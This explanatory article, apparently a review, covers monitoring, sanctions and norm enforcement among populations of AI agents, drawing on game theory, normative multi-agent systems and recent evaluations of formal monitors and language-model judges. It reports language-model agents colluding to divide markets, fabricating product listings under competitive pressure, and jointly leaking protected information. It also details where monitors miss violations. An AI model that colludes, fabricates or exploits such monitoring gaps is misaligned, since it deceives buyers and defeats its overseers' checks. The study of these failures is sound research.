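# Monitoring, Incentives and Norm Enforcement in Societies of AI Agents

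## What it means to govern a society of agents

Governing a society of AI agents means keeping them within shared rules while they act for different people and pursue different goals. An agent is software that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, such as a program built on a language model that trades, books travel or edits code for its owner. Governing a single agent run by one company mostly means testing and correcting it. When hundreds of agents with different owners share a market or code base, someone also has to detect violations, attach consequences to them, and adjust those consequences as the agents adapt.

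An *agent society* is a population of agents with their own goals that interact repeatedly under shared rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) illustrates what it means for agents to have their own goals by contrasting a coding team with a market. In the team, one agent drafts a plan, another writes the code and a third reviews it. They share a single purpose, so only the team as a whole acts independently. In a market, each trader pursues its own profit and may ignore or undermine what the market's operator wants. Lee and colleagues also require real autonomy and a large population in sustained contact, and by that stricter standard they find that no full agent society exists yet. Researchers have so far learned from smaller or simpler groups that have only some of these properties.

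### The public goods game

Rules would matter much less if the best choice for each agent were also the best for the group. In a *social dilemma* it is not: each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Economists study this with the public goods game, and Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran a version with convenient numbers. Four players hold 20 tokens each. Without seeing the others' choices, every player decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the four players share it equally, whoever paid in. If g₁ to g₄ are the contributions, player 1 ends the round with

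(20 − g₁) + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

tokens. The 0.4 is 1.6 divided by four. A token in the pot is therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it, who loses 0.6 by giving.

| Players who give all 20 tokens | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 80 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
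| All four | 32 | – | 128 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The top row is an equilibrium because a player who starts giving while the others keep falls from 20 tokens to 8. The bottom row is best for the group but is not an equilibrium, because a player who stops giving rises from 32 tokens to 44. Keeping everything earns a player 12 more tokens than giving everything, no matter what the other three do.

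In theory, repeating the game does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a selfish reason to give in round ten, so giving in round nine cannot earn goodwill for round ten, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fehr and Gächter's human players moved toward this prediction over time but did not quite reach it. In the final round, between 53 and 75 per cent of them contributed nothing and the rest contributed little, though contributions held up far better when players could pay to punish each other.

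*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) put seven language model agents in the same position, with the same endowment and multiplier. The agents could also choose to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Some models gave most of their tokens and others kept most of them. The equilibrium is therefore a benchmark for self-interested behavior but a poor predictor of what any particular model will do.

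### The loop

A *norm* is a rule about what agents must, may or must not do, which they are able to break. Suppose the four players adopt the norm that everyone contributes all 20 tokens. A *monitor* observes behaviour and judges whether an agent broke a norm. Here it reads the contributions after each round and flags any shortfall. The *sanction* is the consequence of a judged violation, in this case a fine of 15 tokens; in other systems it might be a warning, a suspension or removal. The *controller* carries out the sanction according to stated rules and may also change the agent's standing, for instance by putting it on probation. A player who keeps everything while the other three give now ends with 29 tokens instead of 44, which is less than the 32 it would have had by giving. An agent that learns from its results starts to contribute, the monitor observes the new behaviour in the next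 round, and the loop continues.

A *planner* acts on the same loop more slowly. It tracks how the whole group is doing, rather than judging single acts, and keeps adjusting taxes, subsidies or rewards to steer the agents toward a collective goal. In the four-player game, it could replace the fine with a subsidy of 0.7 tokens for each token contributed, funded by a flat charge on all players. This would raise the private return on a contributed token from 0.4 to 1.1, so players would gain by contributing. A planner can also change the norms themselves. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervision system in which one part continuously checks the agents' behaviour against the current norms and another uses the results to decide whether to revise them.

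The parts depend on each other. If the monitor in the example misses half of all shortfalls, the expected fine falls to 7.5 tokens. That is less than the 12 tokens an agent gains by keeping everything, so selfish agents go back to keeping everything.

These definitions don't specify who enforces the norms. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes between systems with a single enforcing authority, systems that give enforcement powers to a subset of the agents, in effect a police force, and systems in which agents hold themselves to the norms. When agents sanction or report each other, this is usually called *peer enforcement*.

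### Blocking, punishing and changing the rules

A system can protect a norm through *regimentation*, which makes the forbidden action impossible, or through *enforcement*, which leaves the action possible but detects and sanctions violations. For example, agents from several companies might share a code repository where a second agent must review every change before it enters the main version. Under regimentation, the server refuses unreviewed changes. Under enforcement, it accepts every change, scans the log each night, and suspends any agent that skipped the review. *Meta-governance* is the set of rules for changing the rules, the monitors and the sanctions. In the repository, it determines who may switch off the server's check or replace the nightly scanner, and how many of the companies must agree first.

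Regimentation has the advantage of leaving no violations to find, but it only works where a designer can build the barrier. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. For example, the server can count reviews but cannot block a careless one. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that an agent sometimes ought to break a rule, as when a driver exceeds the speed limit in an emergency. If a fault takes the companies' service down at night and no reviewer is available, a server that refuses the repair prolongs the outage. Under enforcement, an agent could install the repair and explain why afterwards.

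Sanctions only work on agents that value what they stand to lose. For this reason, Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, favours regimentation at the physical boundary of a building, where a checking system would sit between agents and the equipment and block forbidden commands. He concedes that the checker is itself a model that makes errors, so it needs auditors, and agents need some recourse when it blocks them wrongly. A system that uses regimentation instead of sanctions therefore still needs meta-governance.

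### Where the ideas came from

Computer scientists first approached the problem as one of design. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building with a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. A single programmer could not plan for all of them, and robots that negotiated at every meeting would never get anything done. The paper instead proposed a *social law*, a restriction that designers fix in advance and every programmer obeys. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiation or an arbiter.

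Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out how much such laws lengthen robots' journeys on a square grid with n rows and n columns. One law makes every robot snake through all the cells in a fixed order. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach a nearby cell. A more elaborate law, for robots that can sense their neighbours, lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first. Robots can then travel close to their best routes. Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that finding a good law automatically is NP-complete in general, so in practice the search can become unmanageable as the system grows.

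These guarantees hold only if every programmer follows the law, and the theory included no monitoring or sanctions. That assumption is mild for a law requiring robots to keep right. A robot that expects the others to keep right does best by doing the same, so the law is a Nash equilibrium. This is not true of a law requiring agents to contribute all 20 tokens. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer.

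The field of *normative multi-agent systems* began with the assumption that some agents will violate norms. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) therefore treats norms as soft constraints, which the system has to enforce by monitoring behaviour and applying sanctions. Earlier specifications had often just ruled out illegal behaviour, without specifying what should happen when it occurred. Researchers in the field turned to deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, because it can describe an act as both forbidden and possible. Boella and colleagues defined a normative multi-agent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms and the system specifies how far agents may modify them, so the definition itself included meta-governance. The same editors' *Introduction to the special issue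 on normative multiagent systems* (2008) reported a shift from a legal view of norms toward an interactionist one, which gives more weight to norms that arise from dealings among the agents.

In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, her Nobel lecture published in 2010, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom summed up decades of work on how real communities manage commons, such as fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that many people use and anyone can overuse. She had looked for specific rules that successful communities shared, but the rules varied too much, so she looked for more general regularities. In long-lived systems, the monitors were users or answered to them, and sanctions were graduated, starting very low and becoming stronger for repeat offenders.

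Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles against 91 later studies and the 77 cases those studies described. Accountable monitors had the strongest support of any principle. Among cases with enough information to judge, 27 of 29 successes had them, compared with 1 of 9 failures. The difference was smaller for monitors of any kind, which were present in 32 of 35 successes and 10 of 28 failures. Who pays and supervises the monitors may explain why accountability matters. In one forest in Nepal, households paid and supervised the guards. In another, local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and overextraction was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

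Graduated sanctions were less closely associated with success, appearing in 13 of 17 successes and 7 of 19 failures. Cox and colleagues think they help because a light first penalty keeps the community together while serious offenders still face real punishment. Some of the critics they review reply that communities with strong social ties hardly need sanctions. These are all correlations across modest numbers of cases, and poor outcomes can lead to enforcement rather than result from it. One analysis of 95 Indian forests found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards once the forest was already in decline.

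Ostrom also reports a field experiment in Colombia on rules imposed from outside. Villagers who played a harvesting game under an imposed limit, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round, took more than villagers who had no imposed limit but could talk to each other. She interprets this as outside regulation crowding out voluntary restraint, though the low inspection rate may also partly explain the result.

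### Why the subject came back

Shoham and Tennenholtz had to imagine a hundred machines with a hundred programmers, but language models have made such situations ordinary. A tenant, a landlord and an energy supplier can each send an agent into the same building, and none of them can inspect the others' software. Most safety work still examines one model at a time. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses a class of failure, because agents that each pass their own tests can still settle into collusion once they interact. In simulated markets, language-model agents have divided up products among themselves without being told to. Each was pursuing the goal its owner gave it, so auditing any one of them would have revealed little wrong.

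Ghoroghi observes that the recent literature on such agents is rebuilding parts of the older field "largely without contact" with it. He thinks the rebuilt versions lack the older field's theorems. One of his examples comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to produce a desired outcome among self-interested players. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, no set of trading rules can always be efficient, balance its budget and leave both parties willing to take part. A team unaware of this result could spend a long time looking for rules that cannot exist.

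His claim is an informed judgement based on a selective narrative review, but others had made similar complaints. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether researchers are reinventing the wheel, and *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) urges builders of language-model agents to use existing work on norms, roles and organisations. There are exceptions. Pierucci and colleagues propose a governance graph, a public, machine-readable list of the standings an agent can have and what moves it between them. They draw openly on electronic institutions, an older kind of software that admits agents to defined roles and applies sanctions. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) studies the new models from within the older field.

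However, the older tools need to be adapted for language-model agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that norms in classic systems were formal, verifiable statements, whereas a language-model agent's norms come mostly from its training and from instructions in ordinary language. A program can check "contribute 20 tokens" against a ledger, but a monitor has to interpret "be a helpful assistant" before it can check whether an agent complied.

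## How a monitor decides that a rule was broken

Suppose several agents share a test machine, and a norm requires any agent that takes it to return it within three rounds. The server logs every "take" and "return" with the agent's name, and the monitor reads this log. A designer has to write the norm so that a program can test it against the log. If the program finds a violation, it sends the controller a case containing the agent's name, the rule, the round and the relevant log lines. In the system that Pierucci and colleagues built, a component called the Oracle does this job, turning public market outcomes into cases backed by evidence.

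Monitors differ mainly in how they state and test the norm. Formal monitors check a log of events against a logical rule, statistical monitors set limits on measured quantities, and language-model judges read transcripts against a written policy.

### Formal monitors

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) writes norms of this kind as conditional obligations, each with a triggering condition, a result the agent must bring about, and a deadline. Here, taking the machine triggers an obligation to return it by the end of the third round afterwards. An automaton, which is always in one of a few states and changes state as events arrive, can test this norm.

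| Current state | What the log shows this round | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Agent takes the machine | Three rounds left |
| Three rounds left | No return | Two rounds left |
| Two rounds left | No return | One round left |
| One round left | No return | Violation |
| Any state with rounds left | Return | Free |

An agent that takes the machine in round 4 has until the end of round 7 to return it. If it doesn't, the automaton enters the violation state. The monitor only has to store the automaton's current state, however long the log grows.

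A rule to return a machine needs a deadline, because otherwise no finite log can show that an agent broke it. If the rule is "return the machine eventually", the agent might still return it in the next round. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that finite logs also cannot show violations of some formulas in temporal logic, the standard language for rules about sequences of events.

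*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applied a formal monitor to language-model agents in four case studies. The monitor raised no false alarms on 50 ordinary dialogues in each study, and it blocked every violation the agents committed under attack. However, its design guarantees perfect detection if the system extracts events from the dialogue exactly. The hard part is extracting events such as "the customer gave consent" correctly.

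### Statistical monitors and language-model judges

A statistical monitor flags an agent when some quantity passes a threshold. Suppose a rule forbids bulk copying of a database, and compliant agents average 20 requests an hour while copying agents average 35, both with a standard deviation of 5. If the counts follow a bell curve, the threshold determines both the *true positive rate*, the share of violations the monitor flags, and the *false positive rate*, the share of compliant behaviour it flags.

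| Flag above | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 requests | 98% | 16% |
| 30 requests | 84% | 2% |
| 35 requests | 50% | 0.1% |

Changing the threshold can't reduce both false alarms and missed violations. Reducing both requires a measurement that better separates agents that broke the rule from those that didn't. Statistical monitors are most useful where no single act breaks a rule. For example, Pierucci and colleagues use measures of market concentration to detect collusion.

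The weakness of monitors that flag unusual behaviour is that such behaviour is not always forbidden. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a monitor that learns which limits to enforce from samples of normal behaviour. It caught 18 of 20 violations but also rejected some legitimate runs. Half of those runs had inputs up to five times longer than expected or took up to ten times longer than expected to process. The rest departed from the workflows in the samples.

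A language-model judge can check for violations of norms that nobody knows how to write as an automaton, such as "do not make deceptive claims". *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) used one in simulations where agents competed as marketers, chatbots or fishing businesses. The judge read an agent's last three rounds alongside the norms, then scored the latest round 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation, with a short justification. Only scores of 1 counted as violations. A more expensive model agreed with this judge on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and the cheaper judge's errors were mostly missed violations. However, the two models may share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that either is right.

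### What a monitor with partial sight can detect

Any monitor is limited by what it observes. Bulling and colleagues describe a monitor by the runs it cannot tell apart, where a run is a full history of the system. After each run, the monitor is left with a set of runs that might have occurred. If all of them violate the norm, it reports a violation, and if all of them comply, it reports compliance. If the set is mixed, it reaches no verdict, which they call *indifference*. A monitor is *sound* if every violation it reports is real, *complete* if it reports every real violation, and *sufficient* if it is both.

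Monitors that cannot individually tell whether a norm is broken can sometimes do so by combining their observations. Suppose a norm requires exactly one of two agents to be on duty, and one monitor sees only the first agent while another sees only the second. Together the monitors can always tell whether the norm is broken, but neither can ever tell alone, because the answer also depends on the agent it cannot see.

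Bulling and colleagues also give an example in which two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two must never be on the narrow stretch together. A monitor that checks only which car gets through first misses the case where both enter and leave at the same moment. Three other monitors each detect one way the left car can enter wrongly: when the right car is waiting, already inside, or entering at the same moment. Each misses some violations, but together they catch every one. Checking whether a given set of monitors can catch every violation is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

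When better sensors are too expensive or impossible, Alechina and colleagues propose replacing the norm with the closest one that the monitor can test. In their example, the speed limit is 60 mph, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. It can't enforce the real limit because it can't distinguish 60 from 70. The best replacement is a ban on exceeding 70. This misses drivers at 70 but never punishes anyone who obeyed the original limit, and no other testable norm with that guarantee catches more violations. But agents who learn of the replacement can treat 70 as the limit.

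A monitor can also infer actions it did not observe. If the log shows the test machine in one room and later in another, some agent must have moved it. In the experiments in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, monitors that reconstructed unobserved actions detected more violations than traditional monitors did.

The same limits apply to language-model judges. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct transcripts from a simulated customer-support desk and inserted one fault into each, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct transcripts just as often, because the request and reply were the same in both.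 The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct transcripts when it was given every step and instructions to check each one.

Even a full transcript may not contain the fact that determines whether an agent broke a rule. For example, an agent might send a file to a contractor whose access ended yesterday, and nothing in the conversation would show that it had ended. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a benchmark of such cases and a monitor with access to a graph of the organisation's people, files and permissions. The monitor simulates each proposed action on the graph and checks whether the result would break a rule. It reached 93 per cent accuracy.

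### Why most flags can be wrong

Violations are usually rare, so even a good monitor's flags are unreliable. Suppose a monitor with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent checks 1,000 actions, of which 20 are violations. On average, it will flag 18 of the violations and 49 of the permitted actions, so only about 27 per cent of its flags will be correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
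|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Compliant actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27 per cent, are right. A controller that fined every flagged agent would mostly fine innocent ones. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of all actions that are violations, is low. If 20 per cent of actions were violations, the same monitor would produce 180 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, so 82 per cent would be right.

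A second check on the flagged cases would remove most of the wrong flags if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 correct flags and only 2 or 3 of the 49 wrong ones, so about 87 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. This would take 67 extra checks, and missed violations would rise from 2 to about 4.

Repeated runs of the same judge are not independent checks, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three runs of his step-checking judge, which raised the time per transcript from about 10 to 30 seconds without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 replies containing an invented promise, and in 32 of those cases none of the three runs had flagged anything. A different kind of monitor or a human reviewer is more likely to make different mistakes.

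Operators also need many compliant examples to establish that a false positive rate is low. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct transcripts, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. If 5 per cent of real transcripts contained faults, the share of flags that were correct could be from 55 to 100 per cent.

False alarms also accumulate across rules. If a monitor tests each action against 23 rules and each test has an independent 1 per cent false positive rate, it will flag about 21 per cent of compliant actions. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) examined checks against 23 rules and found that better rule descriptions reduced false alarms. Given only definitions of the rules, one model caught 85 per cent of violations and interrupted 15 of 60 compliant actions. When examples were added, it caught 96 per cent and interrupted 4.

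### How accurate language-model judges are

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to check whether a simulated flight-booking assistant followed four policies that required interpretation, such as suggesting a return flight where appropriate. Two of the researchers also labelled 208 cases and disagreed on only one. In the other 207, they found violations in 20 per cent of cases, while the judge reported them in 77 per cent. The judge missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms, so just 24 per cent of its flags were right. When asked again, it gave the same answer more than 90 per cent of the time, which shows that a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. The researchers then rescored everything with fixed rules, though they acknowledge that such rules may miss violations that depend on meaning.

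*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) found the opposite error, missed violations, in a committee of three recent models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3). The committee agreed with human reviewers on 24 of 30 runs from one benchmark, but it caught only one of the five violations the reviewers had found. A monitor that never flagged anything would have agreed with the reviewers on 25 runs. Cohen's kappa between the committee and the reviewers was 0.14, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two human annotators working separately reached 0.52 on the same runs, so the cases were hard for people too. Five violations are too few to estimate precisely how often the committee misses them.

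The wording of a policy can change a monitor's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested judges on the same agent transcripts with differently worded policies. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction, so the judges were taking the policy into account. But rewording a policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, beyond the variation from asking again. For three of the four small models, the most disruptive rewording was moving the exceptions to the front. For a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than asking again did.

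Judges can also miss particular kinds of violation. Mohammadi's step-checking judge did well on skipped steps but poorly on invented promises in the final reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. Of the four invented sentences he used, the judge caught one every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A smaller model had a true positive rate of 99 per cent, but it was useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 transcripts.

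Detecting a fault is also easier than identifying its type. The step-checking judge detected 257 of 300 faults but misidentified the type in 74 of them. If the penalty depends on which rule an agent broke, a judge like this could trigger the wrong sanction even when it correctly detects a fault. Because results vary so much between models and policies, operators need to test their own judge on labelled cases that include plenty of compliant behaviour.

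### When several agents cause the harm together

Sometimes a monitor can see that harm occurred but not which agent to hold responsible, which is called the *attribution problem*. Suppose a fish stock recovers only if the total catch is at most 100 tonnes, and five agents catch 25 tonnes each. A natural test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular agent. Without any one of them, the catch would have been 100 tonnes, so all five are responsible under this test. If a sixth agent also catches 25 tonnes, the total is 150, and removing any one agent still leaves 125, so no agent is responsible under the test even though the harm is worse.

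Individual quotas solve this case by turning a limit on the group into a norm for each agent. Such norms are harder to write when the harm comes from a combination of actions that nobody anticipated. Pierucci and colleagues describe how several agents can each disclose something harmless, while the pieces together reveal what a policy was meant to protect. A monitor that reads one agent's transcript at a time would find nothing wrong. Pierucci and colleagues also list attribution among the open challenges in preventing collusion.

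With language-model agents, researchers can delete messages from a conversation and see whether the violation still occurs. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compared a causal method called CDA with frontier models that read the transcript to identify the responsible messages. The models found deliberately planted messages almost perfectly. In the agents' own operational conversations, deleting the messages chosen by OpenAI's Astra prevented as many violations as deleting those chosen by CDA, but Astra's selections were twice as large. When asked for the smallest sufficient set, Astra chose 2.8 messages on average, and violations still occurred in 16 per cent of cases after those messages were deleted.

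Over-selection matters little if the aim is to stop the harm, but if the aim is to sanction agents, some could face penalties for messages that made no difference. CDA only looks for what produced an action, so another monitor has to decide whether the action broke a policy.

### Checking everything or taking a sample

Formal checks need so little computation that they can usually cover every action. Language-model checks vary more in speed and price. At 10 seconds per transcript, Mohammadi's judge would need almost three hours to check 1,000 transcripts on one workstation. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* found eight models that could check single actions by coding agents for at most $0.50 per thousand requests, answering 95 per cent of requests within three seconds. At those prices, an operator has little reason to check only a sample of single actions, but checking every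 long transcript or having people review every case can still be too expensive.

If a monitor with a true positive rate of 90 per cent checks a random tenth of all actions, it has a 9 per cent chance of catching any given violation. An agent that commits ten violations has a 61 per cent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.91¹⁰), and after 25 violations the chance is about 91 per cent. Sampling therefore suits small, repeated violations better than a single irreversible act. It also reduces the number of false alarms, but not their share of all flags. In the example with 1,000 actions, it would produce about two correct flags and five wrong ones, and the share of correct flags would still be 27 per cent.

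An operator can combine the two approaches by running a monitor that uses few resources on every action and a more resource-intensive one on the flagged actions. The operator should also send some unflagged actions to the second monitor to find out what the first one misses. The sample may need to be large. In the example, 2 of the 933 unflagged actions are violations, and a random sample of 100 has about an 80 per cent chance of containing neither.

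Someone also has to pay for monitoring. Fines are an unreliable source of money when agents can leave and rejoin under new identities. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and Kash (2016) instead have agents pay for the system's services in tokens, which fund rewards for agents that monitor others. They proved that in some settings this leads to an equilibrium with no violations, and that in others some violations always remain but the designer can make their probability as small as desired.

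## How large a penalty must be, and when it works

A penalty can affect an AI agent in three ways. Training can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A message can change what the agent reads before it acts. A charge can take money from the agent's owner. These methods differ in who can use them, how fast they work and who bears the loss.

### How a penalty reaches an agent

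In reinforcement learning, a developer runs an agent many times and adjusts its weights so that actions followed by a penalty become less likely. The change lasts and applies to every copy of the model. But a market operator cannot retrain other companies' agents. Training can also teach an unintended lesson. Pierucci and colleagues describe a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. An agent penalised in training could likewise learn a habit that matches the norm only in the training cases.

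An operator without access to the weights can put the penalty in the agent's context, the text the model reads before it acts, for example as a schedule of fines or a notice that the agent's rating has dropped. The penalty takes effect immediately, but only while this text stays in the context, and models may interpret it differently.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied this channel in a simulated marketplace where agents wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, agents fabricated at rates of 63 to 80 per cent even when instructed to be honest. The platform then lowered the ratings of sellers who drew complaints, which reduced their sales. Fabrication dropped sharply when agents also received a short note, only after their rating fell, telling them to reconsider what might have caused the loss. Agents whose ratings never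 fell kept fabricating. Stating the rating rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning. However, the note is part of the seller's software, so a platform would need owners to install it or would have to send it in a message that the agents read.

Charging the owner works whether or not the agent understands the penalty, because the owner can retrain the agent, rewrite its instructions or withdraw it. This is slower, and it only works if the owner notices the charge and can trace it to the agent's behaviour. The currency of the fine also matters. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers special currencies for agents, partly to stop a crash among agents from spreading to the human economy. The same insulation would weaken fines, because an owner loses little when an agent pays in a currency that nobody can exchange for money or computing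 time.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice. A person breaks the law if doing so offers more expected utility than any other use of the same time. If an offence brings income Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing an amount f, the expected utility of the offence is

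p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into utility. For a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about average income, this comes to Y − pf. If g is the extra income from violating rather than complying, the agent has no reason to violate when

p × f ≥ g

The *deterrence condition* is that the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain. If the gain is 10 and the monitor catches half of all violations, the penalty must be at least 20. Pierucci and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the penalty must exceed the largest gain any agent could make by deviating. That is enough only if the monitor catches every violation.

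False alarms raise the required penalty further, because they make compliance costly too. A violator gains g and loses, on average, the true positive rate times f. A compliant agent loses the false positive rate times f. Compliance therefore pays when

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × f ≥ g

With a gain of 10 and rates of 90 and 5 per cent, the penalty must be at least 10 ÷ 0.85, or about 11.8. If the monitor checks only some actions, both rates fall in proportion, so the penalty must be larger.

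| Share of actions checked | Smallest sufficient penalty | Compliant actions wrongly fined | Average loss per compliant action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.8 | 1 in 20 | 0.6 |
| One in five | 58.8 | 1 in 100 | 0.6 |
| One in a hundred | 1,176 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.6 |

Compliant agents lose the same amount on average in every row, because the fine grows as fast as wrongful fines become rarer. In the last row, most compliant agents pay nothing for a long time, but a single wrongful fine is 1,176, which could bankrupt a small owner. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 per cent would reduce the average loss to about 0.1. A compliant agent that earns less per action than it loses to wrongful fines does better to leave.

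No penalty is large enough to deter violations if violators and compliant agents are flagged at the same rate, as they were by Mohammadi's judge that saw only the request and the reply. A fine based on its flags would cost both groups the same on average, however large it was.

Yang and colleagues designed their penalty for a platform that receives complaints but never learns which listings were false. If the platform deducts reputation in proportion to complaints, honest sellers suffer because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. Suppose 5 per cent of satisfied customers do this, and each round's deduction equals the complaint rate. If sellers recover a quarter of their lost reputation each round, an honest seller settles at 80 per cent of full reputation. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaint rates below a threshold, about 7.5 per cent in their experiments.

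They also make the penalty heavier for sellers with better reputations, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so report fewer of their lies. At their setting, a top-rated seller loses 4.6 times as much reputation as a seller rated zero for the same excess of complaints. That ratio depends on how quickly they assume scrutiny declines, and a platform could not infer that rate from complaints alone.

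### Certainty and severity

Whether a penalty deters a risk-neutral agent depends on its probability multiplied by its size, so a 20 per cent chance of losing 50 deters as much as a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The second policy needs only a twentieth of the inspections. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, society minimises its losses by making the probability of conviction very small and the punishment very large.

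He did not think this described real offenders. Judges widely believed that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment, and the estimates he cites for seven kinds of serious crime in the United States mostly agree. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, so rare but heavy punishment is no longer the best policy. An operator would need to measure how agents respond to risk before relying on rare, heavy fines.

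### When the inspector also chooses

So far the chance of inspection has been fixed, but an inspector may inspect less often when violations become rare. Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation and pays a fine of 50 if inspected. The inspector spends 3 on each inspection, always detects a violation if there is one, and gains 30 from detecting it.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
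|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | Agent −40, inspector +27 | Agent +10, inspector 0 |
| Agent complies | Agent 0, inspector −3 | Agent 0, inspector 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If agents always violate, the inspector gains by inspecting, but constant inspections make agents comply. The inspector then saves money by stopping, and agents gain by violating again. In the Nash equilibrium, both sides randomise. Agents are indifferent between violating and complying when the chance of inspection times 50 equals 10, so the inspector inspects 20 per cent of the time. The inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the chance of a violation times 30 equals 3, so agents violate 10 per cent of the time.

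Doubling the fine to 100 halves inspections to 10 per cent but leaves violations at 10 per cent, because the fine does not affect the inspector's payoffs. Halving the cost of an inspection to 1.5 halves violations to 5 per cent. Tsebelis (1990) argued that under a wide range of conditions, harsher penalties change what the police do but have no effect on crime at equilibrium. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same conclusion with two other models, one where both sides have incomplete information and another where they have more strategies.

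The result assumes that the fine is larger than the gain from a violation (otherwise agents would violate even under constant inspection), that both sides have settled into the equilibrium, and that the inspector's benefit from a catch does not depend on the fine. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) disputes the last assumption. It calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent, and it uses tax evasion as its main case. For example, if the inspector's only benefit is the fine it collects, a fine of 50 gives a violation rate of 6 per cent (3 ÷ 50), and a fine of 100 reduces it to 3 per cent.

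The result also disappears if the inspector can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If an operator programs its monitor to inspect 25 per cent of actions whatever it finds, the expected fine is 12.5 and self-interested agents comply. A higher fine would then let the operator inspect less without encouraging violations. Keeping to the rate takes discipline because the operator pays for inspections that find nothing, but automation helps by making each check cheaper. If a check costs 0.01 instead of 3, even an inspector that responds to violation rates will keep inspecting until only about 1 action in 3,000 is a violation.

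### Agents with little to lose

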